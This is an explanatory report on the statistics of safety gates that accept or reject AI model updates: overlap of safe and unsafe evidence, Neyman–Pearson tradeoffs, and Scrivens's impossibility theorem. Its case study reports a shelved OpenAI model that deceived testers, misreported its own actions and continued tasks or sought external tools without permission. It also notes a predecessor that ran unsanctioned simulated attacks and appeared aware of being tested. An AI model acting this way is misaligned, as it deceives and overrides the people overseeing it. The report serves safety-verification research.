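# Can a binary safety classifier separate safe from unsafe model updates when their distributions overlap?

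## Accepting or rejecting an update, and the two ways to be wrong

A safety gate is a rule that accepts or rejects proposed changes to an AI model. It is meant to accept changes that make the model more useful and reject those that make it more dangerous. In its simplest form, the gate is a binary classifier, which labels each change "safe" or "unsafe". In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that, under fairly general conditions, such a classifier cannot keep accepting improvements indefinitely while the total risk stays bounded. The difficulty arises when safe and unsafe changes look alike on the available evidence.

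### Updates, proposers and evidence

An update is any proposed change, large or small. A developer may replace all of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with a newly trained set. With a low-rank adapter, a much smaller change, the original parameters stay fixed and training adjusts only pairs of thin matrices, whose products the model adds to its existing matrices. Scrivens tests a gate on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, using an adapter with 147,456, roughly a thousandth as many. An update to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, may leave the parameters alone and change the standing instructions in its prompt or the tools it can use.

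*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for systems that improve themselves by updating a trained model, its training procedure or its task code. In this framework, the evidence for approving an update must be about the thing being changed. Tests on one saved copy of a model support installing that copy, but not adopting the training procedure that produced it, because the next run of the procedure makes different random choices and may produce a worse model.

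The proposer can be a team of engineers, an automated training loop or the model itself. Wu and colleagues describe a loop that proposes a lower learning rate (the size of the steps in training), trains a branch of the current model with it and measures higher accuracy on development data. A separate set of tests then compares the branch with the current model, and the gate uses the results to decide whether to install the branch. In their framework the proposer cannot modify the tests, the gate or the record of how much error the gate has already risked, so an update cannot rewrite the tests it has to pass.

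The gate predicts whether an update is safe because checking the ground truth would be impractical. Scrivens represents the ground truth as an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that labels every update correctly as safe or unsafe but needs exhaustive simulation or a formal proof to do so. The gate has to use fewer resources, so it reduces an update with perhaps millions of parameters to a short list of features and decides on those alone. Two updates with the same features therefore get the same treatment, even if one is safe and the other is not. Across many proposals, the features of the safe updates follow one distribution, P+, and the features of the unsafe updates follow another, P−. Overlap is the extent to which the two distributions produce the same features.

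### A real rejection: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release over concerns researchers had raised in internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

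The evidence came from alignment tests, which assess whether a model follows human intentions. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to reach external tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the predecessor, gives examples of such tests. They check whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about code, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. They also include a simulation based on the company's internal coding traffic.

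Here the update was a whole new model, and the gate was a group of people applying a company standard to test results. The ground truth was whether the model would have caused serious harm once released. Nobody knows the answer, and nobody will observe it directly because OpenAI withheld the model. The rejection may have been a mistake, and it had downsides for OpenAI either way. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to models from Anthropic, a competitor, and that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference.

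An accepted update is easier to check afterwards than a rejected one, though the check may be inconclusive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's safety overview found it better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. On the day of the GPT-6.1 news, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. The two findings point in different directions on closely related behavior. Jackson reports that the model often appeared to be aware that the setting was simulated, so the institute's results leave some doubt about what it would do in a real one.

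### Error rates, thresholds and the trade-off curve

A gate can be wrong by accepting an unsafe update or by rejecting a safe one. Each mistake has its own rate:

- The false accept rate, δ, is the probability that the gate accepts an update, given that the update is unsafe.
- The true accept rate, TPR (for "true positive rate"), is the probability that the gate accepts an update, given that the update is safe.
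- The false reject rate is the probability that the gate rejects an update, given that the update is safe. It equals 1 − TPR.

The false accept rate covers only unsafe updates, and the other two cover only safe updates. Accuracy combines both groups into a single figure, which can be badly misleading. If 5% of proposals are unsafe, a gate that accepts everything is 95% accurate but has a false accept rate of 100%.

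Most gates compute a score from the evidence, higher for updates that look safer, and accept an update when its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer unsafe updates through, but also fewer safe ones, because the same cutoff applies to both.

Plotting the true accept rate against the false accept rate at every threshold gives the trade-off curve, or receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A gate that rejects everything sits at the corner where both rates are zero, and a gate that accepts everything sits at the opposite corner. Gates that ignore the evidence lie on the diagonal between them. For example, a gate that accepts a random 30% of all proposals accepts 30% of both the safe and the unsafe ones. A useful gate lies above the diagonal.

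For example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow two normal distributions with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart. With the threshold set for a false accept rate of 1%, the gate accepts about 37% of safe updates. Loosening the threshold to a false accept rate of 5% raises the true accept rate to about 64%, while tightening it to 0.1% lowers the true accept rate to about 14%.

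Developers do move their thresholds. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. In its account of the work leading to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it used the time to strengthen, among other things, its "alignment training and thresholds". A stricter threshold moves the gate along its existing curve, so it accepts fewer unsafe updates but also rejects more safe ones. Better alignment training, if it works, makes fewer of the proposed updates unsafe in the first place. Better tests are a third remedy, and they would change the curve itself.

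### The base rate and what gets through

The error rates describe the gate. They do not give the share of accepted updates that are unsafe, which also depends on what the proposer sends. Write π for the base rate, the share of proposed updates that are unsafe. A proposal is both unsafe and accepted with probability πδ, and both safe and accepted with probability (1 − π)TPR. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the share of accepted updates that are unsafe, which is Bayes' rule applied to the gate:

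P(unsafe | accepted) = πδ / (πδ + (1 − π)TPR)

For example, a gate with a false accept rate of 1% and a true accept rate of 37% might screen 10,000 proposals, of which 5% are unsafe.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3,515 | 5,985 | 9,500 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Total | 3,520 | 6,480 | 10,000 |

These are expected counts. The gate accepts about 5 unsafe updates and 3,500 safe ones, so unsafe updates make up about 0.14% of what it accepts, down from 5% of what it received. More than nine in ten of the rejected updates were safe, and each of them cost money to produce.

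The same arithmetic is simpler in odds. Before the gate, the odds that a proposal is unsafe are 1 to 19. Acceptance multiplies those odds by δ/TPR, here 1/37, which gives 1 to 703. The gate determines only this multiplier, so the result also depends on the starting odds, which the proposer determines. If half of all proposals were unsafe, the same gate would let through about 50 unsafe updates and 1,850 safe ones, and the unsafe share of accepted updates would rise to 2.6%.

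In real systems, the base rate is usually a guess. Measuring it would require true labels for a representative sample of proposals, including rejected ones, and the gate was meant to make that labeling unnecessary. The base rate can also drift. An automated proposer that searches for high-scoring updates may find more that look safe but are not, and then the error rates measured on earlier proposals no longer hold either.

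### Three things "reliable" can mean

Whether a gate can reliably separate safe from unsafe updates depends heavily on what "reliably" means. In the weakest sense, *better than chance*, the gate only has to accept safe updates at a higher rate than unsafe ones (TPR > δ). A gate that accepts 51% of safe updates and 49% of unsafe ones meets this standard.

A more demanding reading is *low error in one decision*. The false accept rate must be small while the true accept rate stays high enough for the gate to be useful. The gate in the worked example arguably qualifies, since it rejects 99 of every 100 unsafe updates and accepts more than a third of the safe ones. This may be the reading that matters to a developer deciding on a single release.

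The strictest reading, *bounded risk over a sequence*, requires the chance of accepting even one unsafe update to stay below some limit over a long run of decisions, while useful updates continue to pass. The gate in the example fails this test. Each proposal has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe proposal has a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that a given proposal is both unsafe and accepted is 1 in 2,000. If the proposals are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe acceptance reaches one half after about 1,390 proposals, by which time the gate has accepted roughly 490 updates. It reaches 99.3% after all 10,000 proposals, even though the gate's error rates stay the same throughout.

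Wu and colleagues observed this pattern in a controlled experiment, though with a milder kind of failure. Their system adjusts the settings of a program that computes integrals numerically. They had calculated the program's results under every setting beforehand, so they knew the true effect of each proposed change. One of the gates they tried relied on a quick screen of eight sampled comparisons. Over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, at one of two error tolerances, this gate accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. The rounds were not exactly alike or independent, but if they had been, an error chance of only about 3.6% per round would have produced that figure. "No improvement" includes changes with no effect, so the experiment measures how errors accumulate, not how often real updates are dangerous.

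A long sequence of decisions is plausible, even though a company makes only a handful of major release decisions a year, because a rejection is usually followed by another candidate. OpenAI has said it will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks after shelving Astra. Gates are also moving into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). An automated loop that modifies its own model could face a gate far more often.

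One bad acceptance can matter a good deal in such a loop because later updates start from the model the gate installed. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an old copy of a model is often possible, but the resources already spent and the opportunities on another path may be gone. They therefore bound the probability of any wrong acceptance over the whole run at a level the user chooses, e.g., 5%. Because a gate could satisfy this bound by rejecting every proposal, they also judge it by the improvements it retains.

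This report's question uses the strictest reading, which sums risk over all decisions. Scrivens states it as two conditions on an endless sequence of updates: the false accept rates must have a finite sum, and the true accept rates must sum to infinity. The first condition leaves some chance that no unsafe update ever passes, which is a weaker promise than capping the total risk at 5%. The second rules out a gate that effectively stops accepting updates.

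Scrivens's sum leaves out the base rate and adds the false accept rate at every step, as though every proposal were unsafe. In the worked example the sum is 100, while the expected number of unsafe acceptances is 5. Including a constant base rate would make the sum twenty times smaller, but it would still grow without limit if the false accept rate stayed at 1%. To meet the first condition, the gate has to lower its false accept rate toward zero as proposals keep arriving. On a fixed trade-off curve, that means also accepting a smaller and smaller share of the safe updates. How quickly that share falls depends on how much the safe and unsafe distributions overlap.

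## What it means for safe and unsafe updates to overlap

Overlap is a relation between two distributions of evidence, so it depends on both the updates and what the gate measures. The same updates can overlap almost completely on one set of measurements and not at all on another. Different ways of quantifying overlap can also give very different results.

### The shared area

Suppose the evidence is a single safety score. Plot the scores of safe updates, P+, and of unsafe updates, P−, as two curves that each enclose an area of 1. The area that lies under both curves is the overlap coefficient. If p+(x) and p−(x) are the heights of the curves (the probability densities) at score x, then

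overlap coefficient = ∫ min(p+(x), p−(x)) dx

The overlap coefficient is 0 when the two curves share no area and 1 when they coincide. Pastore and Calcagnì explain in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* (2019) that it equals one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a gate, the relevant event is acceptance, so the total variation distance is the largest TPR − δ that any gate can reach, and the overlap coefficient is the smallest possible sum of the false accept and false reject rates.

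Another common measure is the AUC, the area under the trade-off curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen safe update scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks such pairs no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it always ranks them correctly.

The overlap coefficient and the AUC have simple formulas when the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and means Δ standard deviations apart. The curves cross halfway between the means, and the tail of each curve beyond the crossing has area Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The overlap coefficient is the total area of the two tails, 2Φ(−Δ/2). The AUC is the probability that a safe score exceeds an unsafe one. In units of the shared standard deviation, the difference between the two scores is normal with mean Δ and standard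 deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(Δ/√2). *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives a more general form of this result.

| Separation Δ | Overlap coefficient | Largest TPR − δ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 98% | 2 points | 0.52 |
| 1 | 62% | 38 points | 0.76 |
| 2 | 32% | 68 points | 0.92 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 95 points | 0.998 |

At Δ = 2, a threshold halfway between the means gives a false accept rate and a false reject rate of about 16% each, which add up to the 32% in the table. The AUC of 0.92 suggests better performance because it averages over every threshold, including lenient ones that no safety gate would use. At a false accept rate of 1%, the true accept rate is only 37%, as in the earlier example.

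The formulas also rely heavily on both distributions being normal. Pastore and Calcagnì compared the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students, whose means differed by 0.24 standard deviations. The normal formula gave an overlap of 91%, while an estimate based on the actual shapes of the two distributions gave 66%. The gap is much larger if the safe updates are those close to the current model, the unsafe ones form a shell around them, and both groups have the same mean. The formula then gives an overlap of 100%, although the groups have no update in common.

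### Absolute continuity and the likelihood ratio

A gate can run safely forever even when the safe and unsafe distributions overlap heavily. Suppose 1% of safe updates carry a mark that no unsafe update carries, and the other 99% look exactly like unsafe ones. The overlap coefficient is 99%, but a gate that accepts only marked updates has a false accept rate of zero and a true accept rate of 1%, so it can keep accepting improvements indefinitely without risk.

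The distribution of safe updates, P+, is absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution of unsafe updates, P−, if every event that has zero probability under P− also has zero probability under P+. This rules out any mark that appears on some safe updates but on no unsafe ones. A gate that accepts unsafe updates with probability zero therefore also accepts safe ones with probability zero. The condition applies in only one direction, so it still allows a mark that appears on some unsafe updates but on no safe ones, which would help the gate reject updates but not accept them.

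Shared support does not guarantee absolute continuity. Two distributions share support when they give positive probability to the same regions of evidence, however small. Suppose the scores of safe updates are always exact fractions, with every fraction possible, while the scores of unsafe updates follow a normal distribution. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number, so the distributions share support. But a normally distributed score has zero probability of being an exact fraction, so a gate could in principle separate the two groups perfectly. The example is artificial, but the distinction matters for the argument that overlap is unavoidable.

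A bounded likelihood ratio is a stronger condition than absolute continuity. It requires that p+(x)/p−(x) never exceed some constant M. A gate with false accept rate δ then has a true accept rate (TPR) of at most Mδ, so halving δ also halves this limit. Two normal distributions with equal spread and different means fail this condition, because the ratio grows without limit toward the safe end of the scale.

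Rényi divergence covers the ground between absolute continuity and a bounded ratio. For an order α other than 1, its definition is

D_α(P+‖P−) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln ∫ p+(x)^α p−(x)^(1−α) dx

When P+ is absolutely continuous with respect to P−, the integral is the average over unsafe updates of the likelihood ratio raised to the power α. A higher order gives more weight to updates that are far more likely under the safe distribution than the unsafe one. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never falls as the order rises, and that at infinite order it equals the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the divergence is αΔ²/2, which is finite at every finite order.

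Four examples show how little these properties have to do with the size of the shared area.

| Safe and unsafe scores | Overlap coefficient | P+ absolutely continuous? | Largest likelihood ratio | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of safe updates carry a unique mark, the rest match unsafe ones | 99% | No | Infinite | Infinite |
| Safe: density e^(−2\|x\|); unsafe: standard normal | 75% | Yes | Unbounded | Infinite |
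| Normal distributions, Δ = 4 | 4.6% | Yes | Unbounded | 16 |
| Safe: uniform from 0 to 1; unsafe: uniform from 0 to 100 | 1% | Yes | 100 | 4.6 |

With the uniform distributions, a gate that accepts scores from 0 to 1 passes every safe update and only 1% of unsafe ones. This gate would be excellent for a single release, but lowering its false accept rate by any further fraction requires rejecting the same fraction of safe updates.

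Scrivens's impossibility theorem assumes absolute continuity and a finite Rényi divergence at some sufficiently high order above 1, but it doesn't require a large shared area. When listing the theorem's exceptions, Scrivens treats infinite divergence as equivalent to perfect separability. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that equivalence only for orders below 1. The second row of the table shows their counterexample for higher orders, where the divergence is infinite at every order above 1 although the two distributions share three quarters of their area.

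### If safety is a fixed function of the parameters

Scrivens's oracle labels each parameter vector either safe or unsafe, never both. If the gate's evidence is the full parameter vector, P+ gives probability 1 to the set of safe vectors and P− gives that set probability 0. The overlap coefficient is then zero, so the theorem's main assumption fails in parameter space, and a gate that accepts exactly the safe set makes no errors.

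Overlap can still arise in the evidence, for example when a gate receives summary features instead of the full parameters. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens trains gates for a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. A controller is unsafe if the robot's center enters an obstacle. The test runs use fixed random seeds, so the parameters fully determine the label. But some of the gates receive only 13 numbers, such as the overall size of each weight matrix and the mean, smallest and largest parameter. Swapping the two rows of the output matrix leaves all 13 numbers unchanged but swaps the two components of the force on the robot, so a safe controller can have the same features as an unsafe one.

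Finite tests also make safe and unsafe updates overlap. An update that misbehaves on 2% of prompts passes a check of 10 random prompts about 82% of the time, and when it passes, the check can't distinguish it from an update that never misbehaves. Scrivens fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under two such checks. All 42 checks passed in a run with 10 adversarial prompts, but 20 of 49 failed in a run with 50 prompts from five attack categories. According to Scrivens, the shorter check would have missed those violations.

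The outcome may also depend on factors outside the model, such as its users, its inputs and the other systems it interacts with. The same parameters can then cause harm in one deployment and none in another, so safe and unsafe updates overlap somewhat even when the parameters are fully known. A developer can still give each update a fixed label by defining "safe" as "the probability of harm is below a chosen limit". But that probability is harder to establish than a single outcome, so in practice the gate has to estimate it from finite tests.

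All these cases lead to the same formula. Let h(x) be the probability that an update with evidence x is unsafe, and let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is

p+(x)/p−(x) = [(1 − h(x))/h(x)] · [π/(1 − π)]

Absolute continuity means that h(x) is above zero for essentially all the evidence that safe updates produce. A bounded ratio also requires h(x) to stay above some fixed positive value. If the base rate is 5% and no evidence brings the probability of an unsafe update below 1%, the ratio cannot exceed 5.2. A gate with a false accept rate of 1% then accepts at most 5.2% of safe updates. The severity of the problem therefore depends much more on how convincing the best evidence for safety can be than on the typical update.

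### Compressing the evidence cannot reduce overlap

Safe and unsafe updates can overlap in their summary features even when they don't overlap in their parameters. No further calculation on the features can remove this overlap, because applying the same operation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart (the data-processing inequality).

Any gate that works on the features is also a gate on the full evidence, since it can compute the features first and then decide. The best gate on the full evidence is therefore at least as good as the best gate on the features at every false accept rate. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the corresponding inequality for Rényi divergence at every order from zero to infinity, including when the processing adds random noise. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes that one-to-one maps, which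 lose no information, leave such divergences unchanged.

Compression can remove all the information that separates safe updates from unsafe ones. For example, an update might change two settings, each equally likely to end up high or low, and be safe if they match and unsafe if they don't. Knowing both settings is enough to label every update correctly, but knowing just one doesn't help, because a high setting is equally common among safe and unsafe updates. Dropping one setting therefore raises the overlap coefficient from 0 to 1.

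For the robot controller, the inequality implies that a better classifier cannot recover information missing from the 13 features. That requires evidence the features do not already determine, such as the results of a new simulation. Scrivens also gave some gates the 240 parameters together with the 13 features, 253 numbers in all. Because the features are calculated from the parameters, including them adds no information. A simulation with fixed seeds adds none either, since the parameters already determine its result, but running it gives the gate a result it could not have worked out itself.

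### Is overlap unavoidable?

Scrivens calls the overlap assumption "structurally unavoidable" and gives three reasons. One is that if safe and unsafe updates were perfectly separable, the set of possible safe updates would itself be an error-free oracle, and no gate would be needed. This doesn't establish overlap, because such an oracle exists by definition in the full parameter space, and the gate is needed only because the oracle is impractical to consult.

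The geometric consideration is more substantial. Spelled out, it needs the following premises:

1. **Updates.** Parameters vary continuously, and the proposer can send updates to every region of parameter space. Adding normally distributed noise to each parameter has this effect.
2. **Safety.** A smooth boundary separates the safe parameter vectors from the unsafe ones.
3. **Features.** The gate observes far fewer numbers than there are parameters. The updates that share a given set of feature values then form a whole surface. For the robot, 13 features leave surfaces of at least 227 dimensions.
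4. **Features and safety together.** Each of these surfaces crosses the safety boundary, so that every set of feature values comes from some safe and some unsafe updates.

If all four hold, unsafe updates can produce any evidence that safe ones can, and P+ is absolutely continuous with respect to P− for reasonably smooth features. The theorem also requires the likelihood ratio to be moderate enough for the Rényi divergence to be finite. Scrivens asserts that the divergence is finite for normally distributed updates and a piecewise smooth boundary, but only at orders near 1. If the false accept rate at the nth decision shrinks in proportion to 1/n², the theorem requires a finite divergence at some order above 2.

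The fourth premise is the weak point. Scrivens derives it from transversality, the property that smooth surfaces in general position cross at an angle wherever they meet instead of merely touching. Such surfaces need not meet at all, however. Scrivens refers to an appendix for the full geometric argument, but the appendix doesn't contain one. The stated conclusion, that every *neighborhood* of feature values contains both safe and unsafe updates, is also slightly too weak. It gives shared support but not the absolute continuity the argument needs.

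The premise can fail when the gate observes only how far an update moves the parameters from those of the current model. If the current model is safe with some margin, every sufficiently small change is safe too. The updates at a given distance form a sphere, and the smallest spheres lie entirely on the safe side of the boundary. A gate that accepts only very small changes therefore has a false accept rate of zero and a true accept rate above zero, even though the proposer can send updates everywhere, the boundary can be perfectly smooth, and the evidence is a single number.

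Scrivens uses this rule as a verification gate and sets the limit using a proof that every update within a certain distance is safe. But the rule itself is a binary classifier on a one-dimensional feature, so it contradicts the claim that safe and unsafe updates must overlap on any such feature. How much the gate helps depends on the size of the updates. For the robot controller, Scrivens reports that fewer than one in a million random updates fall within the proven distance at the scale used to test the classifiers. When the updates are about 30 times smaller, roughly half do.

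The premises about the updates can also fail. A developer may restrict proposals to a set of changes that avoids the safety boundary, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier could then succeed. Rounding the parameters to a limited set of values (quantization) also takes the updates outside the continuous setting. Scrivens leaves that case to future work but notes that rounded updates may still overlap in much the same way.

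Scrivens cites as evidence separations of 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated-robot benchmarks. If the features were normally distributed with equal spread, these would correspond to overlap coefficients of 96% to 98%. But the distance between means cannot establish this much overlap, as the shell example shows. It is even less informative about absolute continuity, which depends on rare evidence at the safe extreme. Overlap is plausible for most easily computed summaries of a large model, but a developer would have to check it for the particular evidence a gate uses.

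### Distributions that are disjoint but hard to tell apart

If safe and unsafe updates don't overlap, a perfect classifier exists mathematically, but people may not be able to find it or run it in a reasonable time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some distributions don't overlap, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

In the robot experiment, gates that received all 240 parameters also let unsafe controllers through. One of these gates was a deep neural network that had labeled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. Scrivens takes the failures of all the gates as confirmation that overlap imposes a ceiling on performance. But overlap cannot explain the failures of the gates with the full parameters, because safe and unsafe controllers did not overlap in the inputs those gates received. More likely, 1,000 examples were too few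 to learn a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions.

Computing the label was feasible in this experiment. The oracle took 410 milliseconds to run on one controller, against about 0.01 milliseconds for the distance check, so a developer who accepted the slower check could have labeled every update correctly by the experiment's own definition of safety. No comparable oracle is practical for a large language model in open-ended use. Scrivens lists as an open problem whether keeping total risk bounded while accepting improvements indefinitely is computationally hard as well as statistically limited. The theorem on overlap does not answer that question, because it applies even to a gate with unlimited computing power, provided that safe and unsafe updates overlap in the evidence the gate uses.

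## The best possible trade-off in a single decision

The safe and unsafe distributions determine a best possible trade-off curve. For each false accept rate, the curve gives the largest share of safe updates that any gate can accept. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a gate reaches this curve by accepting the updates with the highest ratios of safe to unsafe likelihood.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose the evidence is the outcome of a test suite, with four possible results.

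| Test result | Share of safe updates | Share of unsafe updates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Minor warning | 40% | 9% | 4.4 |
| Several warnings | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Serious failure | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |

A developer who tolerates a false accept rate of 1% should accept only clean results, which lets through 30% of safe updates. At 10%, the gate can also accept minor warnings and let through 70% of safe updates. At 5.5%, the gate should accept every clean result and a random half of the minor warnings, for a true accept rate of 50%.

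The order matters because accepting clean results adds 30 percentage points of true accepts for each point of false accepts, while accepting minor warnings adds only 4.4. A gate that accepted only minor warnings would have a true accept rate of 40% and a false accept rate of 9%. Accepting the clean results first, and then minor warnings until the false accept rate reached 9%, would raise the true accept rate to 66%.

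Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, in 1933. Let g(x) be the probability that a gate accepts an update with evidence x. Let g* be the gate that accepts when the likelihood ratio p+(x)/p−(x) is above a threshold t and rejects when it is below t. When the ratio equals t, g* accepts at random, with the probability that brings its false accept rate to exactly the permitted level, δ*. The lemma is that no gate with a false accept rate of δ* or less has a higher true accept rate than g*.

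The proof, which follows lecture notes from LSU, compares g* with any other such gate g:

1. Consider the product (g*(x) − g(x)) · (p+(x) − t·p−(x)). Where the likelihood ratio is above t, g* accepts with certainty, so neither factor is negative. Where it is below t, g* never accepts, so neither factor is positive. Where it equals t, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative.
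2. Adding up the product over all evidence gives (TPR* − TPR) − t(δ* − δ) ≥ 0.
3. Since δ is at most δ* and t is not negative, TPR* is at least TPR.

The threshold t is also the slope of the best curve, which is how many more safe updates the gate accepts, in percentage points, for one more point of false accepts. The slope falls as the gate becomes more lenient, so the curve bends downward. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Binary hypothesis testing* gives another reason for this shape. Tossing a coin to choose between two gates yields error rates on the straight line between theirs, so the best curve cannot fall below that line.

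The base rate, which is the share of proposals that are unsafe, does not affect the ranking of updates. By Bayes' rule, a higher likelihood ratio always means a lower probability that the update is unsafe. A gate that used the exact probability could therefore reach the best curve by accepting the updates with the lowest values. In practice the developer has to estimate the probability, and a gate with poor estimates falls below the curve.

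Ranking updates by a safety score can be much worse than ranking them by likelihood ratio. Suppose safe scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while unsafe scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, perhaps because some unsafe updates exploit the test. A very high score is then evidence that an update is unsafe. A gate that accepts scores above 4.65 has a false accept rate of 1% but accepts only 0.013% of safe updates, far fewer than the 1% it would accept by choosing 1% of all updates at random. The best gate with the same false accept rate accepts only a narrow band of scores around 1.33, rejecting anything higher, and accepts 2.4% of safe updates.

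### The trade-off for normal distributions

When the two distributions are normal with equal spread, scores can be measured in standard deviations, with unsafe scores centered on 0 and safe scores on Δ. The likelihood ratio at score x is then e^(Δx − Δ²/2). This ratio rises with x, so the best gate accepts every score above some cutoff c.

An unsafe update exceeds the cutoff with probability δ = Φ(−c), so c = −Φ⁻¹(δ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A safe update exceeds it with probability Φ(Δ − c). Substituting for c gives

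TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

The formula also applies to several independent features with equal spread. The log of the likelihood ratio is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and Δ is the straight-line distance between the two means.

| Separation Δ | AUC | TPR at δ = 1% | TPR at δ = 0.1% | TPR at δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.0087% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% | 0.3% |
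| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% | 23% |

At Δ = 4, the gate has an AUC of 0.998 and performs very well at a false accept rate of 1%, but at a rate of one in a million it rejects 77% of safe updates. The AUC barely reflects this because it averages over all false accept rates, and those below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range. Even a complete failure there can lower the AUC by at most 0.001. To accept 90% of safe updates at a false accept rate of one in a million, a gate would need a Δ of about 6.

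*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses the same formula, but there a small separation is desirable, because differential privacy limits how well anyone can infer from a published result whether a particular person's data went into it. The paper describes a separation of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 6 as giving almost no privacy. A safety gate that has to work at very low false accept rates needs a separation close to that last value.

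*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the fact that, for normal distributions, TPR/δ never falls as the gate becomes stricter. At Δ = 2, this ratio is about 37 when δ is 1% and nearly 3,000 when δ is one in a million. The updates that the stricter gate accepts are therefore much less likely to be unsafe, but there are far fewer of them.

These figures depend heavily on the tails of the distributions. Laplace distributions, for example, have tails that shrink exponentially, much more slowly than normal tails. If the scores follow Laplace distributions with means again four standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.993. At a false accept rate of 1%, the best gate accepts 91% of safe updates, compared with 95% for normal distributions. At 0.1% it accepts 29% instead of 82%, and at one in a million 0.03% instead of 23%. Measurements at a false accept rate of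 1% are therefore a poor guide to performance at much lower rates, unless the developer has good reason to assume a particular shape for the tails.

### Bounds that don't require normal distributions

A developer may know something about the likelihood ratio without knowing the full distributions. The simplest case is a ratio that never exceeds a constant M. Let A be the set of evidence that the gate accepts. Then

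TPR = ∫_A p+(x) dx = ∫_A [p+(x)/p−(x)] · p−(x) dx ≤ M ∫_A p−(x) dx = M·δ

In the example with unequal spreads, the ratio peaks at 2.36, so no gate with a false accept rate of 1% can accept more than 2.36% of safe updates. The gate that accepts only a narrow band of scores almost exactly reaches this limit. The ratio is also bounded in the Laplace example, at M = 286, which is why that gate accepts so few safe updates when the false accept rate is one in a million.

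MIT OpenCourseWare proves a version that works even when the ratio has no upper limit. For any positive number γ,

TPR ≤ γδ + P+(ratio > γ)

Accepted safe updates with ratios of γ or less make up at most γδ of all safe updates, by the same argument as before. The last term is the share of safe updates with ratios above γ, all of which the gate might accept. For example, if only 2% of safe updates have ratios above 100, a gate with a false accept rate of 0.01% can accept at most 1% + 2% = 3% of safe updates. A low false accept rate therefore restricts even the best gate mainly to updates with exceptionally strong evidence of safety.

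The bound behind Scrivens's impossibility theorem summarizes these strong cases with the Rényi divergence D_α, of some order α above 1. It uses Hölder's inequality, which limits the integral of a product of two functions:

1. The true accept rate is the average, over unsafe updates, of the likelihood ratio multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 for accepted evidence and 0 for rejected evidence.
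2. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by two factors. One is the average of the ratio raised to the power α, with the result raised to the power 1/α. The other is δ^((α−1)/α), because the average of the indicator is the false accept rate.
3. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the average of the ratio raised to the power α equals e^((α−1)D_α).

Together these give

TPR ≤ C·δ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and C = e^(β·D_α)

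The argument also covers gates that randomize their decisions, because replacing the indicator with a probability between 0 and 1 can only make the second factor smaller. Mironov (2017) gives the same short proof in *Rényi Differential Privacy* and traces the bound to earlier work in cryptography. Scrivens calls the bound a standard inequality and claims novelty only for applying it to a sequence of decisions. As the order goes to infinity, β approaches 1 and C approaches M, so the bound approaches M·δ.

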